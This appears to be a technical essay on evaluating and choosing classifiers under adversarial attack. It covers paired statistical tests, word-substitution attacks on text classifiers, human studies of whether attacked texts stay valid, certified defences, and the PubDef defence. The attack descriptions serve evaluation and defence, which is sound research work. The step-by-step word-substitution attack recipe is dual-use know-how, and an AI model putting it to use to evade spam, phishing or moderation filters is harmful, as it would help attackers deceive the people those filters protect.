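In the comparison of nine ImageNet networks, Swin-L had 59.56% robust accuracy and the ensemble 58.50%. On 5,000 images, that is 2,978 correct against 2,925, a lead of 53 images. Each score has a standard error of about 0.70 percentage points. If the scores came from two independent samples, the standard error of their difference would be

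√(0.69² + 0.70²) ≈ 0.98 points.

The lead of 1.06 points is therefore about 1.1 standard errors. Two equally robust classifiers would differ by at least this much about 28% of the time. ConvNeXt-L, in third place with 58.48%, is one image behind the second-place ensemble.

But the samples aren't independent, because the evaluator attacked both networks on the same images. Some images are easy for both networks and some are hard for both, and neither kind helps to separate them. The right comparison is a paired test, which uses only the images on which the results differ. Let b be the number that only the first classifier labels correctly under attack, and c the number that only the second does. McNemar's test, a standard paired test, calculates

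z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

If the two classifiers are equally robust, b and c should be about the same, and z will fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. For Swin-L and the ensemble, b − c is 53, but the published totals don't give b + c. The table shows how much z depends on b + c.

| Only Swin-L correct (b) | Only ensemble correct (c) | Images that differ | z | Chance of a gap this large if equally robust |
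|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 | 174 | 401 | 2.65 | 0.8% |
| 527 | 474 | 1,001 | 1.68 | 9% |
| 1,236 | 1,183 | 2,419 | 1.08 | 28% |

The last row shows what to expect if the two networks' successes on each image were independent. It gives the same answer as the calculation for independent samples. The lead is significant at the usual 5% level if the networks differ on fewer than about 730 of the 5,000 images. That is plausible because one of the ensemble's two networks is itself a Swin-L, but checking it requires the results for each image.

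To run the test, an evaluator needs a list showing whether each classifier survived the attack on each image, with the images in the same order for every classifier. The budget and set of attacks should also be the same for all classifiers. If there are several attacks, the list should give each classifier's worst result on each image. If the weights are public, a company can produce this list by running the attacks itself.

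A paired test accounts only for chance in the choice of images. It can't detect that an attack is too weak against one of the classifiers. With enough images, MeanSparse's lead under AutoAttack would easily pass the test, even though a better attack reverses it.

Choosing the top entry from a long list adds another source of error. If ten classifiers have the same true robust accuracy of about 60%, and an evaluator tests each on a separate sample of 5,000 images, the highest score will be about 1.1 points too high on average, as large as Swin-L's lead. Using the same images for all ten reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A company can avoid it by picking a few candidates with one set of images and comparing them on a fresh set.

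The smaller the lead of one classifier over another, the more test images are needed to show that it is statistically significant. If two classifiers differ on 10% of images, a lead of one percentage point is significant at the 5% level with about 3,800 images. A lead of half a point needs about 15,400, more than the 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set.

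## Do the same criteria work for text classifiers?

An evaluator comparing spam filters, sentiment classifiers or other text classifiers still has to specify which changes to the input don't affect the correct label. This is much harder with text than with images. Nobody can see a pixel's colour value change by one step out of 255, but even the smallest change to a text replaces, adds or removes a character, which any reader can see.

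The closest equivalent to a norm for text is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Edit distance is a poor guide to meaning, because a one-word change can leave the correct label the same or reverse it. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) changed "film" to "films" in a one-line negative review, and a sentiment classifier switched its label to positive. Changing "a good film" to "a bad film" also replaces one word, but it reverses the correct label. A classifier that ignored every one-word change would therefore get either "a good film" or "a bad film" wrong. Two German traffic signs posed the same conflict at a budget of about 9/255, but in short texts it appears at the smallest possible budget, a single word.

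Morris and colleagues therefore replace the single budget with four requirements: the altered text should keep its meaning, introduce no grammatical errors, differ from the original by few characters and not look altered. Not every attacker has to meet all four. For example, someone sharing a pirated PDF can ignore the last one, because the people who download it don't mind if it looks altered.

### Searching 3.5 billion variants

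Most standard attacks on text classifiers replace words, in roughly these steps:

1. Remove each word in turn and see how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. Rank the words by this fall.
2. Take the most influential word and list replacements with similar meanings.
3. Discard replacements that change the sentence too much according to an automatic similarity check, and keep the one that lowers the confidence most.
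4. Move on to the next word, and stop when the label changes.

*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) writes the influence of word wᵢ in text x as

I(wᵢ) = f(x)_y − f(x without wᵢ)_y,

where f(x)_y is the classifier's score for the correct label y. The attacker needs only scores, so this is a score-based black-box attack. The best-known version is TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019).

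Text classifiers are still usually tested with attacks that rely on the classifier's scores. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) tested a new defence with TextFooler and two other attacks from 2018 and 2019, because the standard toolkit has little support for newer ones. Accuracy under attack therefore often means something different for text than for images, because the figure for an image classifier usually comes from white-box attacks, while the figure for a text classifier may show only how well it resists an attacker who can read its scores.

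These attacks try very few of the possible changes. Suppose a text has ten replaceable words with eight alternatives each. Counting the original word, each position has nine options, so there are 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, variants. The steps above would try about 90 of them.

A computer that classified 10,000 texts a second could check all 3.5 billion variants of one short text in four days and so find the exact worst case. A test set of 1,000 such texts would take eleven years. If an attacker may change 13 words of a 44-word news item, with 50 alternatives for each, the item has more than 10³² variants before the similarity check.

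The word-by-word search may not miss much, though. Morris and colleagues compared it with a genetic algorithm, which combines and modifies promising variants. Under the same constraints, the word-by-word search fooled a classifier on 91.1% of film-review sentences with 77 queries per sentence, and the genetic algorithm fooled it on 95.0% with about 3,200. Earlier papers had reported a higher success rate for the word-by-word search, because TextFooler, which uses it, had allowed looser replacements than the attack that used the genetic algorithm.

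### Do the altered texts keep their label?

In the paper that introduced TextFooler, people labeled 100 altered film-review sentences and 100 altered sentence pairs. Their labels matched those of the original texts for 92% of the review sentences and 85% of the pairs.

Later studies were less favourable. Morris and colleagues took 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack and data set, and had ten people rate whether each one preserved the text's meaning. On a scale where 4 means "agree", TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. TextFooler once turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier changed its answer from positive to negative, which seems correct for the altered text.

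Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, tested four attacks on BERT, an early language model that researchers often turn into a classifier. For each attack they showed workers 100 word swaps in context, with five workers judging each swap. Even for TextFooler, the workers agreed at least somewhat that the meaning survived in only 24% of cases. Most attacks swap several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated the share that preserve meaning throughout as

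Σᵢ p(i) · vⁱ,

where p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words and v is the share of swaps that preserve meaning. With v at 24%, an attack that changes two words has about a 6% chance of passing, and one that changes three has about 1%. They concluded that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning.

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people about more than 3,000 texts, including some altered by one of nine attacks on sentiment classifiers. Participants correctly labelled 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. The two studies have four attacks in common.

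| Attack | Successful attacks that preserve meaning (estimate) | Altered texts that people label correctly |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | about 4% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | slightly less | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | under 2% | 71.1% |
| BAE | about 1% | 55.4% |

Both columns can be right, because changing a text's meaning often doesn't change its label. A positive review is just as positive if "soup" becomes "stew". Robust accuracy depends on labels, so Dyrmishi and colleagues are the better guide to it. In their results, people label TextFooler's altered reviews nearly as easily as the originals, but do little better than chance on BAE's. A phishing message, however, has to keep its meaning to be useful to the attacker.

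Participants also judged 60.33% of the altered texts to be computer-altered, compared with 21.43% of the originals. They had read about computer-altered text in the survey, so ordinary readers would probably notice alterations less often.

The results also depend on the task. In *AdvExpander* (2020), people labelled only 71.5% of TextFooler's altered question pairs correctly, partly because of swaps such as "mechanised engineer" for "mechanical engineer". *Elephant in the Room* (2020) found that TextFooler was generally the best of three attacks, and in one setting people rated its texts slightly more fluent than the originals.

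Stricter rules on how text may be changed make attacks much less successful. Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds until people on average agreed, or very nearly agreed, that the meaning was preserved, and blocked changes that introduced grammatical errors. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on long film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews.

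Hauser and colleagues object that these thresholds also reject many acceptable swaps, so the low figures may make classifiers look safer than they are. They also found that TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version rather than the original, so small permitted changes can add up. When they compared every version with the original, the attack's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on AG News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, and from 90% to 49% on Yelp.

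### How invalid texts distort a ranking

Invalid texts affect the choice between classifiers because they favour one that ignores the words an attacker changes. Suppose an attacker alters 100 positive reviews and 30 of them become negative. Classifier V labels all 30 negative, while classifier W labels them positive. On the other 70, V gets 50 right and W gets 40 right. Scored against the original labels, W gets 70 right and V gets 50, even though V is more accurate on both groups.

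| Scored against | V correct | W correct |
|---|---|---|
| The original labels, all 100 reviews | 50 | 70 |
| The labels that readers would give, all 100 reviews | 80 | 40 |
| The original labels, only the 70 valid reviews | 50 of 70 | 40 of 70 |

The usual method of scoring puts W well ahead, although V is better on every kind of altered review.

A classifier could come to resemble W under some defences. Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on texts with many words replaced by loosely related ones, which cut TextFooler's success on Yelp from 90.47% to 29.79%. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, but it is measured on unaltered texts, which would hardly show whether the classifier had learned to ignore real changes of meaning. Hauser and colleagues call it debatable whether a text is still valid after 40% of its words have changed.

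An evaluator can avoid the distortion by having people check the altered texts. Wang, Xu and colleagues (*Adversarial GLUE*, 2021) did this on a large scale for AdvGLUE, an adversarial version of the standard GLUE set of language tasks. They ran 14 kinds of attack, filtered the results automatically, and showed each remaining text to five people. They kept a text only if at least four people agreed on a label and that label matched the original text's.

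About 90% of the texts failed, and Wang and colleagues overstate the problem by presenting all of these as invalid or ambiguous. The automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the texts, many of them because they didn't fool other models, and such texts can still be valid. Of the texts that people reviewed, 30% to 40% failed because the reviewers disagreed, and 20% to 30% because the label had changed.

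The language models of the time also ranked differently on AdvGLUE than on GLUE. ELECTRA had the best GLUE average of six models, at 93.16, but came fifth on AdvGLUE with 41.69. DeBERTa came first with 60.86. The automatically generated word swaps had to fool both BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of similar design, so the benchmark partly tests whether attacks transfer, which puts models resembling those two at a disadvantage. A fixed set of texts also can't measure robustness to an attacker who adapts to the classifier.

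### Defences under the same constraints

Until 2021, researchers mostly tested text defences under different rules. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared eleven defences, all using BERT, under the same limits on similarity, alternatives per word, share of words changed and number of queries. The table gives accuracy on AG News for some of them.

| Defence | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
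|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% |
| Training on altered texts | 94.4% | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 41.2% | 39.3% |

FreeLB++ is a form of adversarial training that alters the numbers representing each word instead of the word itself. RanMASK hides random words in many copies of a text and combines the classifier's predictions. SAFER does the same, but replaces words with random synonyms instead of hiding them.

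FreeLB++ ranks first under TextFooler and TextBugger but seventh of the eleven under BERT-Attack. It is still the minimax choice because it has the highest minimum over the three attacks. The BERT-Attack result deserves less weight than the other two because people in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study found BERT-Attack's texts harder to label correctly than TextFooler's, although the attacks here had tighter limits than in that study.

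FreeLB++ also improves clean accuracy, whereas adversarial training of image classifiers usually lowers it. Li and colleagues created FreeLB++ by removing a limit from an older method. Removing the same limit from another older method raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 21.8% to 45.2%, so much of the ranking may reflect how well researchers had tuned each method.

Two choices by the evaluator also had large effects. SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.8% to 46.6% when the defence used the attacker's synonym list. It rose to 78.6% when SAFER took a vote over its copies instead of averaging their scores. Li and colleagues attribute most of the second gain to the attacker no longer getting useful scores, as with the image defences that tamper with scores.

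Voting also reversed the order of two versions of RanMASK. The version that hid 90% of the words beat the one that hid 5% when scores were averaged, by 37.9% to 21.5%, but lost with voting, by 47.9% to 68.6%. A company that returned only labels would need a label-only attack to find out which version was better.

### Classifiers built on large language models

Larger models are usually more accurate, but they aren't reliably more robust. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues turned models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, into classifiers for spam, film reviews and other tasks. Their attacks added a short string of tokens (words or parts of words) to each text without changing the original wording, so the correct label was less likely to change. They also checked a random sample by hand.

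On film reviews, Howe and colleagues' white-box attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. The smallest and largest Qwen2.5 classifiers tested both had 99.5% clean accuracy on spam, and the larger ones were no more robust. The patterns were similar with black-box attacks, so a company can't use model size as a substitute for white-box or black-box testing.

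The attack success rate rose smoothly as the attacker used more computation, even against adversarially trained classifiers. A single success rate therefore applies to only one level of attacker computation, just as a robustness result for images applies to one perturbation budget. When attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attacker gained an advantage, though a smaller one against larger models.

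*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023), in results added to a later version, found that BERT was more robust than two much larger GEMMA models on three of four misinformation tasks. It measures attacks with the BODEGA score, which *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) also uses:

BODEGA = (1 if the label changes, otherwise 0) × similarity of meaning × similarity of characters

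Both similarities run from 0 to 1. An attack that changes the label with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.72, and one with 0.5 and 0.6 scores 0.30. Poor attacks score lower without a fixed cut-off, but a program estimates the similarity of meaning, so invalid texts can still get credit. On fact-checking, the best attack scored 27% higher against the largest GEMMA model than against BERT. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* suggests that smaller models may be the better choice where people have a reason to attack.

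*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) reports that attacks can reduce leading toxicity classifiers to almost zero accuracy. Switching off one attention head, a component that relates words to each other, restored up to 70.4 points of accuracy to a RoBERTa classifier on the Jigsaw data set and lowered its accuracy on unattacked text by at most 0.6 points. This defence matched or beat adversarial training on Jigsaw, but training on additional data did best on ToxiGen, another set of toxic and harmless texts. The restored accuracy would count towards worst-case robustness only if it persisted under a new attack on the network without that head.

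Changing the language can also reverse a ranking of classifiers. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested three models that newer ones have since replaced.

| Language | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.2% | 89.9% | 77.1% |
| Chinese | 83.8% | 86.0% | 57.5% |
| Hindi | 76.5% | 86.6% | 60.9% |
| Bangla | 70.9% | 87.2% | 58.1% |

Claude leads in English and GPT-4o in Bangla, Chinese and Hindi, but GPT-4o leads there only because Claude raised more false alarms. Claude caught every phishing e-mail in those three languages. The published percentages fit a test with 170 legitimate e-mails and only nine phishing ones, so each missed phishing e-mail lowers the detection rate by 11 percentage points. The test is good evidence about false alarms but has far too few phishing e-mails to show which model attackers could fool more easily.

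### What a guarantee for text covers

Randomised smoothing works for text if the evaluator replaces the added noise with random changes to words. *CluCERT* (2025) replaces random words with similar ones and takes the most common label. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes random tokens, which gives a guarantee against insertions and deletions as well as replacements.

Suppose that each copy of a text loses each token with probability ψ, and that the classifier labels a share p of the copies correctly. If an attacker replaces r tokens, a copy loses all of them with probability ψʳ. Such a copy could equally have come from the original text. The share of correct copies after the attack is therefore at least

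p − (1 − ψʳ).

With two possible labels, the majority vote stays correct as long as this is above one half. If p is 99% and ψ is 90%, the guarantee covers six replaced tokens. If ψ is 50%, it doesn't cover even one. To protect against a few replacements, the classifier therefore has to work with most of the words missing. With ψ at 90%, it sees about 21 words of a 208-word film review and about four words of a 44-word news item.

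Longer texts can lose a larger share of their words and still be recognisable, so Huang and colleagues raise the deletion rate with length. On reviews, spam and unreliable news, this let the certificates cover over 50% more edits on average, with little loss of clean accuracy. Labelling and certifying each text takes about 5,000 runs of the classifier.

The median number of variants covered rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude, but for a 200-token text this amounts to only about four or five more edits. With a vocabulary of 50,000, such a text has about ten million possible one-token replacements, so each further edit multiplies the number of variants by up to ten million.

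A guarantee that covers more edits isn't always better. If a classifier is guaranteed to label "a good film" positive even when any one word is replaced, it must also label "a bad film" positive. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance only approximates similarity in meaning.

Other methods avoid this problem by covering only replacements from a list of synonyms, but the attacker may use a different list. In the ten-word example, one extra alternative per word raises the number of variants from 3.5 billion to 10 billion, so a guarantee for the original list would cover only 35% of them.

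*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that strong white-box tests reduced the robustness of most deterministic defences to nearly zero. One of its guarantees for randomised defences covered about two changed tokens on average. Text classifiers will therefore often tie on worst-case robustness, and it may be necessary to choose between them using black-box results, as Alfarra and colleagues proposed for images.

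## How should a deployer combine the criteria?

The choice is easy when two classifiers tie in worst-case accuracy. More often, one does better against attackers who have its weights and the other does better the rest of the time, like B and A in the example with ten inputs. PubDef is a good real case for testing the rules because its strengths and weaknesses are both extreme. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) describe it in *PUBDEF* as a way to train a classifier that resists transfer attacks and keeps its clean accuracy but has no white-box robustness.

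### A defence against public models

Sitawarin and colleagues think the white-box threat model is unrealistic and propose a much narrower one. Their attacker can download any public model for the same task, attack it with full access, and submit the resulting images to the target. The attacker can't train or fine-tune a network or run attacks that need many queries. The deployer has to stop other attackers by ordinary means, such as keeping the weights secret, returning labels without scores, limiting queries and watching for suspicious accounts.

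PubDef training on CIFAR-10 works like this:

1. Choose four public networks as sources. One has ordinary training, one has adversarial training for L-infinity changes, one has adversarial training for L2 changes, and one has training for corrupted images, such as noisy ones.
2. Run the gradient attack PGD on each source. Make four altered versions of every training image per source, each from a different random start.
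3. At each training step, pick a source S at random and adjust the new network f to reduce the loss ℓ( f(x), y ) + ℓ( f(x_S), y ), where x is the original image, x_S a version altered to fool S, and y the correct label.

Ordinary adversarial training has to attack the network again at every step because its weights keep changing. PubDef's source models don't change, so the company can make all the altered images in advance. By Sitawarin and colleagues' formula for training time, PubDef takes about 28% as long as adversarial training over 200 passes through the training images.

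The method comes from treating the problem as a game. In one version, the defender trains four networks, each against a different source, and chooses among them at random. If the defender and attacker both play optimally, the defender averages 73.0% accuracy. A single network trained against all four sources reached 90.4% to 96.3%, depending on the source.

The main test used 264 transfer attacks, built from 24 public models and 11 attack methods. PubDef had trained against only four of them. Its accuracy was 90.3% against the most successful of those four and 88.6% against the most successful of all 264.

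The 88.6% accuracy comes from one attack run on the whole test set, but the threat model lets an attacker submit several altered versions of the same picture. Only one of them has to work, so accuracy against such an attacker would probably be lower.

The figure also depends on which sources are included. Without the L2 source, accuracy under the most successful attack fell to 60.1%, and without the corruption source it fell to 56.9%. Both are lower than the accuracy of the adversarially trained network discussed below. A company can't know what kinds of model others will publish after it trains its classifier.

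### PubDef against adversarial training

The baseline is an adversarially trained network of the same design as PubDef. Its white-box figure, 58.04% under AutoAttack at 8/255, comes from *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* by Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022). All other figures are from Sitawarin and colleagues.

| CIFAR-10 accuracy | PubDef | Baseline | Ordinary network |
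|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 96.1% | 85.3% | 96.3% |
| Most successful of 264 transfer attacks | 88.6% | 68.8% | 0.0% |
| Square Attack, 1,000 queries | 8.8% | 67.3% | 0.2% |
| White-box attack | 0% | 58.0% | 0% |

The ordinary network's white-box figure is 0% because a transfer attack already fools it every time.

Sitawarin and colleagues also report large leads under transfer attack on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but those comparisons seem unfair to the baseline. For both datasets, the list of surrogates appears to include the baseline network, which would make the strongest "transfer" attack on it a white-box attack. On ImageNet, the baseline kept 36.2% accuracy, close to the 34.96% robust accuracy that RobustBench gives for an adversarially trained ResNet50. The CIFAR-10 baseline isn't on the list of surrogates, so its 68.8% is a real transfer result.

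PubDef's weakness against Square Attack matters because an attacker can run Square Attack without the model's weights. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each query, and they tested this on both networks. The noise level is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1.

| Noise level | PubDef, unaltered | PubDef, Square | Baseline, unaltered | Baseline, Square |
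|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 8.8% | 85.3% | 67.3% |
| 0.01 | 92.6% | 75.6% | 85.2% | 76.5% |
| 0.02 | 88.9% | 79.8% | 85.0% | 78.9% |

Adding noise barely lowers the baseline's clean accuracy but lowers PubDef's by up to 7.2 points. A company cannot get both PubDef's 96.1% accuracy on unaltered images and its 79.8% accuracy under Square Attack. PubDef leads by 0.9 points at the higher noise level and trails by 0.9 points at the lower one, so it would take a paired test to show that either lead is real. The evaluation also used the standard attack, and an attacker who adapts to the noise might do better.

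Returning only labels may be an easier way to protect a classifier. After 1,000 queries of a label-only attack, the smallest change that fooled PubDef averaged about 12/255, compared with 7/255 for the ordinary network and 39/255 for the baseline. PubDef's average is above the usual budget of 8/255, so an attack of that length would probably fail on many images within that budget.

### Four rules

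The minimax rule favors the baseline, because its lowest accuracy is 58.0% and PubDef's is zero. But this choice depends on which attacks the company includes in the threat model. In this table, each row adds an attack to those above it, and neither network uses noise.

| Attacks included | PubDef's lowest accuracy | Baseline's lowest accuracy | Minimax choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from public models | 88.6% | 68.8% | PubDef |
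| Square, 100 queries | 55.2% | 68.8% | Baseline |
| Square, 1,000 queries | 8.8% | 67.3% | Baseline |
| White-box | 0% | 58.0% | Baseline |

A deployer who accepts the minimax rule can therefore still choose PubDef, but only if they are confident they can stop both white-box attackers and attackers who read the classifier's scores.

A company can instead choose the classifier with the higher expected accuracy. This means multiplying the accuracy on each type of input by the share of inputs of that type, then adding up the results. PubDef comes out ahead if

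10.8·c + 19.8·t > 58.5·s + 58.0·w,

where c is the share of unaltered inputs, t the share from transfer attackers, s the share from attackers who use Square with 1,000 queries, and w the share from white-box attackers. The numbers are the differences between the two networks in percentage points.

| Unaltered | Transfer | Square | White-box | PubDef | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95.7% | 84.5% |
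| 80% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 86.2% | 81.4% |
| 60% | 10% | 15% | 15% | 67.8% | 76.9% |

In the middle row, PubDef wins even though one input in ten comes from an attacker who almost always beats it. The minimax rule would reject PubDef here.

A company might also compare worst-case accuracy first and use black-box accuracy only to break ties, as Alfarra and colleagues proposed. It would again choose the baseline, because the two networks are 58 points apart in the worst case and the black-box results wouldn't be used.

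The tie-break matters when choosing between PubDef and the ordinary network, since both score zero under white-box attack. PubDef is 88.6 points better under transfer attack and only 0.2 points worse on unaltered images. It illustrates Alfarra and colleagues' rule much better than their anti-adversary layer, which hardly ever changes a label.

If both classifiers score 0%, the company could check whether they fail equally easily before relying on the tie. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, note that a classifier that resists every change just below the budget and one that resists nothing can both score 0%. They recommend measuring the average size of the smallest change that fools each classifier. Attacks can give only an upper bound on this average, and the method Siedel and colleagues tried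 for a lower bound fell short of their expectations.

The most cautious rule is to discard a classifier only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. PubDef and the baseline each lead on two measures, so the company has to keep both. It even has to keep the ordinary network, because that network leads PubDef by 0.2 points on unaltered images. The rule works better if the company first decides which differences are too small to matter.

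| Rule | PubDef or the baseline? | PubDef or the ordinary network? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax over all the attacks | Baseline | Tie at zero |
| Expected accuracy | Depends on the attackers | PubDef, if more than about 0.2% of inputs are transfer attacks and the rest are unaltered |
| Worst case first, then black-box | Baseline | PubDef |
| Discard dominated options | Keep both | Keep both |

### How many white-box attackers would change the answer?

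In the simplest case, a share w of inputs comes from white-box attackers and the rest are unaltered. Let W be the baseline's white-box accuracy in percentage points. PubDef gains 10.8 points on each unaltered input and loses W points on each attacked one, so the two networks break even when

10.8·(1 − w) = W·w, which gives w = 10.8 / (10.8 + W).

With W at 58.0, the break-even share w is about 16%, so PubDef makes fewer mistakes than the baseline only if white-box attackers send less than that. An error in W would change w only slightly. If a better attack cut the baseline's accuracy to 50%, w would rise to about 18%.

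The threshold is almost the same for attackers who can see scores and make 1,000 queries, because the baseline leads by 58.5 points under that attack. A company that keeps its weights secret but returns scores without a query limit should therefore treat these attackers as if they had the weights.

Transfer attackers, however, weaken the case for the baseline. If every input came from an attacker, and each attacker used either a public model or the weights, the baseline would be the better choice only if more than about 25% of them used the weights.

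The noise that protects PubDef from Square Attack also weakens the case for choosing it, because its lead on unaltered images is only 3.9 points at the higher noise level. If white-box accuracy stayed the same for both networks, the break-even share would fall to about 6%.

The choice of baseline matters most. Sitawarin and colleagues chose one with the same design as PubDef, which is the fair way to test a training method. But a company can deploy any network it can afford to run, including the RobustBench leader. Compared with that network, PubDef is 2.4 points more accurate on unaltered images but 73.7 points less accurate under white-box attack, so the break-even share is about 3%.

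### When some mistakes cost more

These calculations treat all mistakes as equally bad, but they rarely are when someone has a reason to attack. Attackers also tend to cause one particular kind of mistake. A 2020 paper by David Rios Insua and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (not the interview study with the same title), tested a simple spam filter against spammers who added one harmless word to each message. The share of spam that got through rose from 19% to 50%, while the share of genuine e-mails that the filter blocked stayed the same, because spammers don't alter other people's mail.

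Suppose a mistake on an attacked input costs k times as much as a mistake on an unaltered one. Each attacked input then counts k times, and the break-even share becomes

w = 10.8 / (10.8 + k·W).

| Cost ratio k | Break-even share against the baseline | Break-even share against the RobustBench leader |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 27% | 6% |
| 1 | 16% | 3% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.19% | 0.03% |

A ratio below 1 can make sense for a spam filter, since losing a job offer is worse than receiving an advertisement. For a camera that controls entry to a building, letting in one impostor could easily be a hundred times as bad as making an employee try again. At that ratio, the baseline is the better choice once white-box attackers make about one in 500 attempts.

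To use the table, a company only has to judge whether w is above or below the break-even share. If k is 1 and the company is sure that fewer than 1% of inputs come from white-box attackers, it can choose PubDef over the baseline without estimating w more precisely. If k is 100, being sure of this isn't enough to choose between them.

### Predicting the attacker instead of assuming the worst

Adversarial risk analysis is a Bayesian method for estimating shares like w. Game theory usually assumes that each side knows what the other wants and believes, which Rios Insua and colleagues consider unrealistic because attackers hide this information. In their approach, the company treats the attacker's aims and beliefs as uncertain and chooses the classifier d that maximises

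U(d) = Σₐ p(a | d) · u(d, a).

Here u(d, a) is how good the outcome is for the company when it deploys d and faces attack a, and p(a | d) is the probability of attack a given that the company has deployed d. The company estimates this probability by simulating attackers:

1. List what an attacker could do, know and gain.
2. Draw a set of gains, costs and beliefs at random from the ranges that seem plausible.
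3. Work out which attack would be best for an attacker with those gains, costs and beliefs.
4. Repeat this many times. The share of draws in which attack a comes out best is p(a | d).

Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, show how to fill in such a model for malware. Their attacker gains something only when a harmful program passes as harmless. They scale the gains from 0 to 1 and draw them from a distribution that the company can adjust to fit what it knows. They model the attacker's beliefs about the classifier by adding uncertainty to the classifier's own predictions. They use the model to help a classifier allow for likely tampering, but the same simulation could also be used to choose between classifiers.

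The minimax rule is a special case. If the attacker's gain is always the company's loss, and the attacker can carry out any attack for free, then the attacker's best attack is always the company's worst. All the probability falls on that attack, so U(d) is the minimum over all attacks.

One objection is that the probabilities are guesses. Gallego and colleagues admit that modelling the attacker's beliefs is delicate and can lead to an endless regress. An attacker who can't see the company's choice has to predict it, and that prediction depends on what the attacker thinks the company expects. Rios Insua and colleagues stop the regress when the company has no more information to add, and give the remaining possibilities an uninformative distribution.

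Attackers also react to the choice of classifier, which was the best argument for the minimax rule. Adversarial risk analysis accounts for this by making the probability depend on d, whereas the break-even formula uses the same w for both networks.

The difference can be large. In a made-up example, suppose fooling the classifier is worth 100 units to an attacker and a transfer attack costs nothing. Against PubDef, a transfer attack works 11.4% of the time and a white-box attack always works, so stealing the weights is worth 88.6 units. Against the baseline, the success rates are 31.2% and 42.0%, so stealing the weights is worth about 11 units, or about an eighth as much.

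Suppose also that the company doesn't know what it would cost to get the weights, and considers every cost between zero and some maximum equally likely. Attackers get the weights if the weights are worth more than they cost to get.

| Maximum cost of the weights | Attackers who get PubDef's weights | Attackers who get the baseline's weights | PubDef's accuracy on attacked inputs | Baseline's accuracy on attacked inputs |
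|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 44% | 5% | 49% | 68% |
| 400 | 22% | 3% | 69% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 1% | 81% | 69% |

With a maximum of 400, the networks perform about equally well. But a company that had been running the baseline would have seen that only 3% of attackers had the weights. If it assumed that this share would stay the same after switching to PubDef, it would expect 86% accuracy on attacked inputs but get 69%. Attackers can also reuse stolen weights on every later image, so an attacker with many images to submit can justify a much higher cost than one with a single image.

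The maximum cost is a guess that determines the answer, but the minimax rule also requires a guess. A company that leaves white-box attacks out of its threat model assumes they have zero probability, and if it includes them, the choice depends on them however unlikely they are. The Bayesian method at least makes the guess explicit, so others can dispute it. Its results are most useful when the same classifier performs best across the whole range of plausible guesses.

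### An order for using the rules

The four rules are suited to different stages of the decision, and a company can use them in this order:

1. **Set the threat model from the deployment.** The company should include every attacker that the planned type of access allows, and leave out only those it has a specific reason to exclude.
2. **Discard dominated classifiers.** It should ignore differences too small to matter, such as the ordinary network's 0.2-point lead.
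3. **Calculate the break-even share for each remaining pair.** This should include the relative cost of mistakes and the best alternative the company could deploy.
4. **Estimate a range for the real share.** The company should do this separately for each classifier, since attackers may react differently to each.
5. **Choose by expected cost if the same classifier wins across the whole range.** If the winner changes within the range, the minimax rule is the safer way to decide.
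6. **Use black-box results to settle what is left.** They can separate classifiers whose worst-case scores are too close to tell apart.

For a classifier that runs on customers' phones, attackers can extract the weights, and Sitawarin and colleagues say that PubDef is unsuitable. For a private service that returns only labels and limits queries, PubDef could be a better choice than the baseline. But suppose the company thinks white-box attackers might send anywhere from 0% to 3% of its inputs, and a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. The break-even share of 1.8% lies inside that range, so the company would apply the minimax rule and choose the baseline.

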